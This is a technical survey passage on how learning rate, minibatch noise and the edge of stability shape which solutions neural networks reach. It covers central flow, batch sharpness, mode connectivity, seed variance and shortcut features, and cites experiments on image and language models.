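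The network with solutions w₁w₂ = 1 shows the effect. With η = 0.5, the threshold is 4. If training starts very close to (2, ½), where the curvature is 4.25, the residual changes sign at each step and grows. As under label noise, this shrinks the imbalance between the weights, which lowers the curvature. Once the curvature is below 4, the residual decays to zero, the imbalance stops changing, and the run settles at a solution with a curvature slightly below 4. Label noise would have kept shrinking the imbalance until the weights reached (1, 1), where the curvature is 2.

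### The central flow

The exact path at the edge of stability is hard to calculate, especially when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. Cohen and colleagues calculate the average path instead. They replace x² in the formula above with its average over the oscillation, q, which gives

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½q∇S)

To find q, they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η instead of rising further. Only one value of q makes the downward force cancel the upward pressure from progressive sharpening:

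q = −2(∇L·∇S)/|∇S|²

If ordinary gradient flow would lower the sharpness by itself, q is zero and training leaves the edge.

Substituting this value removes exactly the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. The resulting path, the central flow, is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. It follows ordinary gradient flow inside the region and moves along the boundary when it gets there. If several eigenvalues reach 2/η, the flow stops all of them from rising further.

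A larger learning rate η makes the weights move faster along this path, which changes only how long training takes. It also shrinks the region the weights can enter, and this can change which solution training reaches.

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for the central flow is mainly experimental. In the Vision Transformer run, the weights stayed close to the central flow while moving steadily away from ordinary gradient flow. The theory also predicted the average squared size of the oscillations, even with three eigenvalues at the threshold. Cohen and colleagues found similar agreement for several other kinds of network. The predictions become less accurate at larger learning rates. They also tend to be less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, partly because large spikes in the loss can make them inaccurate.

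Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, derives the central flow non-rigorously as a limiting case for steep valleys with gently sloping floors, and notes that the flow can fail in artificial examples. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extend the central flow to momentum, Adam and AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay).

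### A cap on sharpness or pressure on every eigenvalue

Label noise and a large learning rate can both flatten a solution, but under different conditions. The central flow acts only on eigenvalues that have reached 2/η, whereas label noise penalises every eigenvalue. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, so the central flow does not distinguish a solution with eigenvalues 150 and 50 from one with eigenvalues 20 and 10, while label noise favours the second. The two effects are most alike near the threshold, where the label-noise penalty also falls mainly on the sharpest direction.

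The force in the central flow is proportional to the slope of the loss, so it disappears as the network approaches a perfect fit. Label noise continues to exert a force after that.

In the two-cue problem, a large learning rate limits how much the diagonal network can rely on cue 1. When cue 2 is half as large as cue 1, and a share s of the prediction rests on cue 1 with the rest on cue 2, the lowest possible sharpness is 1 + s. At learning rates below 1, the threshold is above 2, so every split is possible. At η = 1.25, the threshold is 1.6, so full-batch descent can't settle at a solution with more than 60% of the prediction on cue 1. It can stop at any smaller share, whereas label noise with a small learning rate would eventually reduce the share to zero.

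If the cues are equal, the learning rate can't favour either one, and the starting weights determine the split between them, as they do under label noise.

Lower sharpness also doesn't guarantee a better solution. In experiments by Even and colleagues, full-batch training with larger steps made diagonal networks worse at recovering a sparse target.

### Which examples gain at the edge of stability?

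A cap on sharpness can change what a network learns before it fits all the data. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested this by splitting a training run into two copies when its sharpness first reached 2/η. One copy kept the original learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. They halved the learning rate of the other, which doubled its threshold and took it away from the edge until its sharpness rose to the new level. They compared the copies at equal values of learning rate times number of steps, so that the slower one had time to catch up.

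The main experiment used full-batch descent to train a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks. Kwag and colleagues tracked four groups of 50 images:

| Group | How they chose or made the images | Effect of staying at the edge, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Inliers | Close to the average image of their class | Slower learning |
| Boundary points | Similar images have a mixture of both labels | Slower learning |
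| Input-outliers | Typical images shifted far away from the other class | Faster learning |
| Output-outliers | Typical images with the wrong label | Faster learning |

These are medians over five seeds, so they are reasonable evidence that the edge favours the same groups from different starting weights. The trade-off also appeared with other networks, optimisers and pairs of classes. It was weaker with more classes and when the run was split well after reaching the edge.

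The central flow may explain why some groups gain. The extra force moves the weights in the direction that lowers sharpness, and a group benefits if this movement also lowers the group's own loss. Kwag and colleagues approximate this by measuring how closely the group's average gradient lines up with the sharpest direction. They identify two conditions for a group to gain.

First, the group's gradient must line up with the sharpest direction. In the original experiment, all the input-outliers of a class were shifted in the same direction, so their gradients reinforced one another. When Kwag and colleagues instead shifted each image by the same distance in its own random direction, the alignment collapsed and most of the advantage disappeared.

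Second, the gradient must remain large. The input-outliers met this condition with squared error. With cross-entropy, an example's gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident in the correct answer. The input-outliers still pointed in the sharpest direction, but their gradients became too small to matter. Only the output-outliers still gained, because their wrong labels kept their gradients large.

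The same pattern appears, more weakly, in ordinary training images. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and the alignment of its gradient with the sharpest direction was −0.11 before the edge and 0.39 at the edge.

Which group gained most also depended on the data. For cats and dogs, the boundary points were farther from their class averages than the input-outliers were, and the boundary points gained most. When the input-outliers were shifted farther, they gained most again. In single-seed tests, when boundary points had dominated the sharpest direction, staying at the edge made the network more resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes in boundary images. When input-outliers had dominated it, the network did worse on that test but better on new images shifted far in the same direction.

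These differences suggest that a learning rate can affect out-of-distribution behaviour without any noise, although one seed is weak evidence. When Kwag and colleagues compared the two copies, they had different losses on each group, so the learning rate was changing which examples the network fitted first rather than selecting among solutions with equal loss. If both copies went on to fit every example, the differences in training loss would disappear, but the functions they learned might still differ.

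### Why SGD stays below the threshold

With small batches, the sharpness of the full training loss usually levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2024 that a different quantity reaches 2/η in plain SGD. For each batch, take the curvature of that batch's loss along its own gradient. The average over batches is the batch sharpness:

average of gᵀHg/|g|²

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the batch loss. SGD steps along g, so this quantity measures the curvature that it meets on a typical step.

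*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) explains why the full-batch sharpness stays lower under SGD. Progressive sharpening stops only when the average squared oscillation, essentially the q of the central flow, reaches a certain size. In full-batch descent the oscillation has to come from instability, but in SGD minibatch noise provides some of it, so the sharpness can settle at a level where the oscillation would die out without the noise.

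The size of the gap follows from a short calculation. Let y be the sharpness minus 2/η, and let v be the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. In one step, the average squared oscillation changes by about

2ηyq + η²v

At equilibrium this must be zero, so y = −ηv/(2q), and the sharpness settles at approximately

2/η − ηv/(2q)

The noise variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so halving the batch doubles the gap, all else being equal. In full-batch training there is no noise, and the gap is zero. The formula assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. Liao and colleagues report that it agreed quantitatively with the gaps they measured in several types of network trained on CIFAR-10.

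Momentum lowers the sharpness limit for small batches, which leads training to flatter regions, and raises it for large batches, which allows sharper ones. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with squared error and momentum β. Batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. At the common setting β = 0.9, the second level is 19 times the first.

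They also matched SGD with momentum to plain SGD by giving the plain version a learning rate of η/(1 − β). With small batches, the two methods reached about the same sharpness but still had different weights and computed different functions, so equal sharpness does not guarantee the same solution.

### Language-model pretraining

Language-model pretraining often takes place at the edge of stability, according to Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from over 100 runs. The models had 43 to 787 million weights, and most runs used AdamW.

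To test whether a run was at the edge of stability, Cai and colleagues replaced the loss around each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at several learning rates. Comparing the sharpness with 2/η wouldn't work here because minibatch noise and AdamW's per-parameter step sizes both move the threshold. A run is at the edge if the simulation becomes unstable at roughly the run's actual learning rate. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times that rate but became unstable at 1.2 times.

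They first had to cancel the approximation's negative curvature, because it makes a quadratic model diverge at any learning rate. Every model had some negative curvature, but after the early warm-up it was at most about a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature.

Many runs were at the edge for much of training, but this depended on both batch size and learning rate. A small model spent more of its training at the edge with batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 than with 256. Below a certain batch size, the simulations stayed stable after the early phase at every learning rate tested. This threshold was higher for datasets on which the model could also use larger batches without a noticeably worse final loss.

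Lowering the learning rate could move a run away from the edge. After a moderate drop, the run sometimes returned, but after a large enough drop it stayed away for the rest of training. Because pretraining usually ends with a falling learning rate, a model can finish in a region where the cap is no longer active. The high learning rate may still have affected what the model learned earlier, but Cai and colleagues measured stability and loss, not which features the models used.

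Raising the learning rate doesn't always make the constraint stronger and more useful, either. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the estimated stability limit averaged only about a tenth of the rate in use, and the runs ended with a higher loss.

### Full-batch training that matched SGD

An older experiment asked whether a noiseless method could match SGD's accuracy. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first with standard SGD and then with the whole training set in every batch. They changed the full-batch method one stage at a time:

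| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| With a limit on the size of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| With a gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| With the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

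Much of the original gap came from training too briefly and from instability, not from the lack of noise. Only adding the gradient penalty closed the rest of the gap. This penalty is η/4 times the average squared length of the gradients on fixed blocks of images, the same term that describes the average effect of SGD's finite steps. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75%. In these experiments, a large learning rate fully replaced minibatch noise only when combined with an explicit version of the noise's average effect.

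The runs in the table still flipped and cropped the images at random. To remove that source of randomness as well, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then scored 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset. This is strong evidence that CIFAR-10 classifiers don't need randomness during training to reach high accuracy, though the two methods may have learned different features.

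Geiping and colleagues suspected that full-batch training looked worse partly because researchers had spent years tuning their methods for small batches. Later evidence from language models fits that suspicion. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) tested Adam with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and found that large batches were much more sensitive to the learning rate and Adam's other settings. A poorly tuned comparison can therefore make large batches look worse than they are.

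### Does a deterministic rule make runs agree?

Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result every time it runs from the same starting weights, as long as the computer rounds every number in the same way. But different seeds usually give different starting weights, and the cap on sharpness doesn't lead all of them to the same solution.

In the two-weight network with η = 0.5, any solution with an imbalance between about −3.46 and 3.46 satisfies the cap. Runs that approach solutions outside this range have to move inward, but little pushes runs already inside it closer together. The cap can reduce the variance between starting points by excluding extreme solutions, but label noise reduces it much further by bringing every run to an imbalance of zero.

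Image classifiers trained without noise also vary in accuracy from run to run. When Geiping and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without altering the images, accuracy varied by ±0.24 percentage points across full-batch runs and ±0.48 across tuned SGD runs. The methods differed in other ways too, so the lack of noise may not explain the smaller spread.

A large learning rate may also amplify tiny differences between starting points, because above the threshold a small difference along the sharpest direction grows at each step, just as the oscillation does. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes training in this regime as chaotic, meaning that nearby starting weights can lead to very different paths. The weights may keep moving within a bounded fractal set and never settle at one point.

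Tuci and colleagues prove an upper bound on the largest gap between training loss and expected loss on new data anywhere in that set. The bound depends on a measure of the set's dimension, which they calculate from the whole Hessian spectrum. Neither the sharpness nor the trace is enough to determine this measure. The bound can explain why a chaotic run might still generalise well, but it doesn't imply that all the networks in the set give the same answer on an out-of-distribution test.

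When the learning rate is near the largest value at which gradient descent converges, the result can be extremely sensitive to the starting weights. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, including a simple case much like the two-weight network. At that largest value, arbitrarily small changes to the starting weights can determine which perfect solution a run reaches, or whether it ends at a saddle point instead. The update rule is deterministic in that case, but nobody could predict the result without knowing the starting weights to unlimited precision.

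Chaos in the exact weights need not have such large consequences. Cohen and colleagues found that the long-term path depends on the average squared size of the oscillations, not on their details. The network's outputs along the central flow were already close to their average over the real run. Two runs could therefore oscillate out of step and still learn nearly the same function, as long as they followed the same central flow. They are more likely to learn different functions if a small early difference puts them on different flows.

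In the single-weight experiment of Kwok and colleagues, both copies used the same minibatches in the same order, so it also tests a deterministic rule, though not full-batch descent. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, or using wider or shallower networks, made the copies less likely to separate, but no combination of these changes prevented separation entirely. The distance between the copies didn't show the exponential growth that a simple model of chaos predicts, so instability along the sharpest direction probably isn't the whole explanation.

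## Can noise move training from one family of solutions to another?

A run that has reached a perfect solution can move to another by drifting along the solution manifold, where the loss stays the same, or by jumping over a barrier of higher loss. In the network with solutions w₁w₂ = 1, a run near (1, 1) can drift along its own branch of the hyperbola. To reach the other branch, it has to pass through weights where the output is zero or negative, so the loss ½r² is at least ½. The lowest crossing point is (0, 0), where the loss is exactly ½.

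### How long a jump takes

Suppose the gradient noise is Gaussian, with variance σ² in every direction. The likeliest way over a barrier is to follow gradient flow backwards. The noise then has to be about twice as large as the gradient at each step, because half of it cancels the downhill pull and the other half moves the weights uphill. Over k such steps the loss rises by about kη|∇L|², and the probability of noise like this is about exp(−2k|∇L|²/σ²). For a barrier of height ΔL, the probability is therefore about exp(−2ΔL/(ησ²)), and the average wait is roughly the inverse:

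steps to cross ≈ exp(2ΔL/(ησ²))

For the hyperbola, ΔL is ½, so with σ = 1 the wait is about exp(1/η) steps. Moving a fixed distance along the hyperbola takes only about 1/η² steps.

| Learning rate η | Steps to move along the branch | Steps to cross to the other branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 490 million |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 5 × 10²¹ |

These figures are rough because the formula omits constant factors and the time that runs spend far out on the branch. But whatever the constant factors are, at small learning rates a run can travel far along its own manifold before it has any realistic chance of leaving it.

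Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, proved upper and lower bounds of this exponential form for the average time SGD takes to reach the lowest minimum of a loss. They also found that the worst trap a run might fall into largely determines this average, even if a more direct route exists. In their example, runs started at the middle of three minima. Some went directly to the lowest minimum, while others first fell into the one on the other side and took much longer. Across 500 runs at each learning rate, the average time grew exponentially with 1/η, as predicted.

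The theorem concerns how long training takes to reach the lowest minimum, so it doesn't directly cover a move between two families that both fit the data perfectly. It also assumes noise in every direction at every point. Minibatch noise vanishes at a perfect solution, so it can't cause a jump from there. Label noise persists but acts in only some directions. On the hyperbola, label noise moves a run near (1, 1) to the other branch only if ηr exceeds 1 in a single step. With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, that requires a label error of about ten standard deviations, which happens roughly once in 10²³ steps.

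These estimates apply to a fixed barrier and a run that has already settled. Early in training, the gradients and their noise are large and the barriers may still be low, so jumps could be much more common.

### Branching a run to see where it would settle

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, looked for early jumps in a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. They trained it using SGD with a learning rate of 0.05 and batches of 50, and saved the weights at many points. From each saved point they branched off a run of full-batch gradient descent. A branch has no minibatch noise, so it should settle in whichever valley the SGD run occupied when the branch split off.

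Branches that split off early ended at sharper points with higher test loss, and later branches ended at progressively flatter ones. Yang and colleagues measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. The same trend appeared in the average over 20 runs.

To find out when a run stops changing valleys, they compared the test images that each endpoint misclassified. The similarity of two endpoints is the number of images that both get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If two networks each misclassify 200 images and share 100 mistakes, their similarity is 100/300, or one third. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its mistakes, so two networks that differ only in neuron order have a similarity of 1.

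Early branches could make quite different mistakes, but after a certain point all branches made similar ones. Yang and colleagues define the freezing time as the earliest point after which every pair of branches has a similarity above a fixed threshold. At most settings, freezing happened by the step when the network first classified every training image correctly. In those cases, the choice of solution was over before the slow drift along a manifold of perfect solutions could begin.

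The branches show directly that the early part of a run affects the final function. They are weaker evidence for jumps over barriers, because gradual movement through one connected region could also change which images a network gets wrong. The flatness trend also has other possible causes. With cross-entropy loss, curvature tends to fall as a network becomes more confident, and in a ReLU network, rescaling the layers changes the curvature without changing the function. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the rescaling but argue that it affects all the branches similarly.

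### Stronger noise gives flatter solutions and more scattered ones

Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500. At each setting they trained 20 networks from the same initial weights, so the runs differed only in their minibatch noise.

The strength of this noise grows with η/B. As η/B rose, freezing came later, with training time measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. The stronger noise led runs from the same starting weights to endpoints that were flatter on average but farther apart. Yang and colleagues measured this spread as the root-mean-square distance of the final weights from their average.

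Average test accuracy hardly changed, but the best of the 20 runs tended to be more accurate when the noise was stronger. That is expected when outcomes vary more, and it helps only someone who trains many networks and keeps the best.

The spread measures distance between weights, so it can grow because the weights are larger or because the networks order their neurons differently. It doesn't show how much more the networks' functions differed. Yang and colleagues also report results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but the main evidence comes from a small network on an easy task.

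### A model with two valleys

A two-dimensional model shows how the same noise could have both effects. One coordinate represents progress in training. Along the other, a single valley gradually splits into two equally deep valleys, one flatter than the other, and the barrier between them grows as training continues. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise is weaker in the flatter valley, which makes that valley harder to leave.

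Let γ be the curvature of the sharper valley divided by that of the flatter one, and let E be the height of the barrier relative to the strength of the noise in the sharper valley. While runs still cross often, the odds of finding a run in the flatter valley are about

√γ · exp((γ − 1)E) to 1

For γ = 2, the odds are about 10 to 1 when E = 2 and 28 to 1 when E = 3. As the barrier grows, crossings become so rare that each run stays in the valley it occupies and the odds stop changing.

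At any given stage of training, stronger noise lowers E and so weakens the preference for the flatter valley. But it also keeps runs moving until a later stage, when the barrier is higher. Yang and colleagues calculate that the delay has the larger effect, so E is slightly larger at freezing when the noise is stronger. In 2,000 simulated runs at each setting, half starting on each side, stronger noise made runs more likely to finish in the flatter valley. This effect required no instability, whereas in Wu, Ma and E's toy problem SGD leaves a minimum that is unstable at the chosen learning rate.

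Without noise, two runs that start on the same side always end in the same valley, and two runs that start on randomly chosen sides do so half the time. If noise erases the influence of the starting side and the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of one valley, any two runs end in the same valley about 84% of the time. The noise therefore makes runs from the same starting point agree less often and runs from different starting points agree more often.

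If the valleys are equally flat, γ is 1 and the odds are even however strong the noise is. Jumps then make the outcome more arbitrary without favoring either valley. This would be true of two cues that differ only in name, because swapping them would leave the curvature unchanged.

### When do runs commit to a region?

The instability analysis in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* gives a date for this commitment in larger image classifiers. It copies a network at a chosen step, lets the noise differ from then on, and tests whether the trained copies are linearly mode connected, with no barrier on the straight line between them. For all but the smallest network, copies that separated at the very start had a barrier between them as high as random guessing. Later copies stayed connected, with a rise in test error below 2 percentage points, from the following points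 onward:

| Network | Images | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later have less time to move apart, which alone might have produced this pattern. A control experiment trained late copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the results were indistinguishable from the original ones. On ImageNet, the point at which the networks become stable is less certain because it depends on the measure. With training error instead of test error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 never did in the range tested.

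The LeNet result seems to conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, who found barriers between digit classifiers that started from the same weights. The two studies used different networks, optimisers and measures. LeNet's error rose by less than one percentage point along the line, but the loss can rise noticeably without changing many of a network's answers.

### Barriers between networks that use different cues

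In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether barriers separate networks that rely on different cues. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, in a position that indicated the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these images relied on the box, while another trained without boxes recognised the objects and ignored the box. Both therefore did well on images with a correctly placed box. Moving the box at random greatly reduced the first network's accuracy but didn't affect the second's.

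The straight line between these networks crossed a loss barrier, but a simple curved path avoided it. Lubana and colleagues also proved that a continuous low-loss path between two such solutions always exists in a sufficiently large network. So a barrier on the straight line doesn't mean that the solutions belong to separate manifolds.

The diagonal network with two equal cues shows the same thing. The weights u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = 0 use only cue 1, and exchanging the pairs gives a solution that uses only cue 2. Halfway along the straight line between them, every weight is ½ and the output is ½ instead of 1. But if u₁ = v₁ = cos t and u₂ = v₂ = sin t, the output is cos²t + sin²t, which is 1 for every t. A run could therefore go from one cue to the other without any increase in loss. The choice of cue is still stable, because the trace is constant along this path and so label noise causes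 no drift along it.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks rely on different mechanisms if there is a loss barrier on the straight line between them, even after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer. They also note that the converse is false, because the line between any two solutions of a linear model has no barrier, whichever cues the solutions use.

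### What neuron order changes

Neuron order complicates all these tests, because averaging the weights of two networks whose neurons are in a different order mixes unrelated neurons. Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the barriers between networks trained with SGD generally disappear once one network's neurons are reordered to match the other's. Lubana and colleagues cite several sets of experiments that support this.

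If the proposal is right, many barriers between seeds are not evidence of different behaviour, and a jump across one is not evidence that behaviour has changed. The two branches of the hyperbola have a similar but simple symmetry, since reversing both signs turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1) without changing the function.

But reordering the neurons did not remove the barrier between the network that used the box and the one that ignored it. Lubana and colleagues matched the neurons by their activations, and a better match might exist. Still, a barrier that remains after matching is much better evidence of a real difference than one measured without matching.

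### Fine-tuning often stays on the same side

Lubana and colleagues also fine-tuned box-reliant networks on images without boxes to test whether further training could end that reliance. At small and medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their starting points and kept using the box when it was present. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated the networks from their starting points, and they became insensitive to the box.

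In one test, 60% of the original training images had a box, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without one. The table shows accuracy averaged over three seeds.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in a random position |
|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% |
| With a term that rewards a barrier | 74.1% | 73.4% |

The last method adds two terms to the loss, and Lubana and colleagues found that it needed both. One rewards a barrier between the new weights and the original ones, and the other makes the network's internal representation similar with and without the box. The small and medium learning rates taught the network to recognise objects but didn't stop it from relying on the old cue. This fits the idea that ordinary fine-tuning rarely leaves the region where it starts. But changing the learning rate changes both the noise and the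 step size, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger noise or larger steps moved the network.

### Text classifiers that separate during fine-tuning

In the box experiment, different training data led the networks to rely on different cues. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found similar barriers between networks trained on the same data. The study compared copies of BERT from the seed study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed determined the data order and the initial weights of a small output layer.

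Some of these classifiers answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first, as in "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog". Others took sentence structure into account. Juneja and colleagues compared the five networks that did best on a test of this shortcut with the five that did worst. Networks within each group had little or no barrier between them on ordinary test sentences, while pairs from different groups often had a large one. Neuron order is unlikely to explain these barriers, because the neurons began in the same positions in every network.

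Juneja and colleagues then grouped all the networks by the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair. This produced two clusters without using the shortcut test results, and a network's cluster predicted its reliance on the shortcut much better than its sharpness did. A similar split appeared among networks trained to recognise duplicate questions. If sharpness is only weakly related to a network's strategy, there is no clear reason to expect noise that favours flat solutions to favour one strategy over the other.

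The clusters also became more distinct during training. Among the duplicate-question networks that relied on the shortcut, some near the edge of their cluster moved toward the other cluster, but those near the centre became more firmly separated from it. More training of the same kind would probably not have stopped the networks near the centre from relying on the shortcut.

The two clusters of sentence classifiers were not exactly equal in performance. They also differed in accuracy on ordinary sentences, so the clusters may partly reflect how well each run learned the main task. Because the seed changed the output layer as well as the data order, the experiment doesn't show that minibatch noise alone caused the split.

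### Can data order alone decide?

An image experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of data order. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were identical. The networks had been pretrained with CLIP, a method that teaches them to match images with captions. After fine-tuning on one kind of object, they were tested on three other kinds, such as textured shapes and photographs of everyday things.

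In two cases the seeds split into distinct groups on all three out-of-distribution tests:

| Network | Objects in fine-tuning | Typical accuracy on the same kind | Result on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Closed squiggles | 99.6% | Nearly 100% for four seeds, much lower for one |
| ResNet-50 | Handwritten characters | 97.4% | Above 80% for three seeds, much lower for two |

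Tartaglini and colleagues say that every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the only randomness was in how examples were grouped into batches. They conclude that the order of the examples determines whether a network finds the general solution. This conclusion holds only if the new output layer, which usually starts from random weights, also started from the same weights in every run.

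Each run lasted only 3,500 steps (70 passes through 6,400 images in batches of 128), so slow drift along a manifold is an unlikely cause of the split, and early divergence is more plausible. Five seeds are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and Tartaglini and colleagues didn't test for barriers between the groups. The two configurations that split also generalised best overall, so the split may appear only when training can find the general solution but doesn't always do so.

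### Is the variation between runs harmless?

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (Jordan, 2024) argues that most of the variation in accuracy between seeds is an artifact of finite test sets. Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. With 64 passes through the data, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other, so a lucky seed had almost no advantage on new images.

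To estimate the real differences, Jordan asked how much accuracy would vary if each network's mistakes on different images were independent. Even equally good networks would then get slightly different scores on a finite test set. For n test images, the remaining variance is

n/(n − 1) × (variance of test error − sum of the variances for single images / n²)

This came to a standard deviation of just 0.03 points. On images like the training data, the networks were almost equally good.

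The networks still made mistakes on different images, though they made about the same number. In a longer version of the experiment, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images. Changing a single initial weight by 0.1% produced almost as much disagreement, 5.14%, which confirms the earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen.

The effect of each source of randomness depends on the length of training. In short runs, varying the initial weights, data order or augmentation alone produced less variation in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes through the data, varying any one of them produced as much variation as varying all three. Runs that shared their initial weights therefore varied about as much as runs that didn't, so the initial weights had little consistent effect on accuracy. Training amplifies every small difference, so noise removes the influence of the starting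 point while accuracy still varies from run to run.

Jordan also found that not all randomness has this effect. The variance in accuracy was over 3.5 times as high in networks trained without augmentation as in networks trained with augmentation on 80% less data, which reached the same average accuracy. Augmentation also teaches the network which changes to an image don't matter, so its randomness may not be what reduced the variation.

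A learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the least variation. Raising it to 1.0 increased the estimated variance of the real differences about fivefold. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that doesn't cause such an increase.

The case for harmlessness weakens when the test images come from a different source. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the real differences between them on five sets of images:

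| Test images | Standard deviation of real accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample of similar images | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The last three sets were designed to differ from the training data. On sketches, the variance was 58 times as large as on ordinary validation images. Jordan acknowledges this as an exception, but it is the case that matters for tied solutions, which can differ only on inputs whose outputs the training data don't determine. Still, a standard deviation of a quarter of a point is small, far smaller than the split in the same-different experiment.

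The networks that did better on one unusual test set were mostly not better on another. Accuracy on sketches explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which also contains many sketch-like images, but accuracies on the other pairs of sets were almost unrelated. This is evidence against a single divide between robust and fragile networks. Networks can also have the same average accuracy while using different cues. If colour gives the right answer on half the test images and shape on the other half, a network that uses only colour and one that uses only shape both score 50%.

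## Do noise and learning rate change which features real networks use?

In real data, two cues seldom predict a label equally well. More often, one cue is always right and a simpler one is usually right. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can recognise most cows by the background, but not the few that stand on sand. Researchers call the reliable cue the core feature and the unreliable one the spurious feature, or shortcut.

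A large network can still reach the same training loss and classify every training example correctly in two ways: by learning the core feature, or by following the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. Researchers distinguish these solutions using test sets in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

### Large learning rates and shortcuts

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran this test at many learning rates. In their Double MNIST dataset, each image contains two handwritten digits. The left digit defines the label, and the brighter right digit agrees with it in 97.5% of training images. Other datasets pair digits with colours, photographs with types of image damage, or photographs with digits. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise gender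 and the shortcut is hair colour.

Most networks were trained with SGD at a constant learning rate and no weight decay until they classified every training image correctly. The learning rate was raised until training failed or test accuracy fell sharply for any seed. The table shows the lowest and highest test accuracy across each range of learning rates.

| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Accuracy |
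|---|---|---|---|
| Double MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0% to 95.7% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% to 91.5% |
| Photographs with image damage | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2% to 47.8% |
| Photographs paired with digits | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% to 47.5% |
| Photographs paired with digits | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% to 35.4% |
| CelebA, worst-performing group | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% to 48.2% |

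Larger learning rates generally gave higher accuracy. The effect was often very large in deep networks but could be negligible in fully connected ones. The CelebA experiment used a pretrained network and the AdamW optimiser, so the pattern isn't limited to plain SGD.

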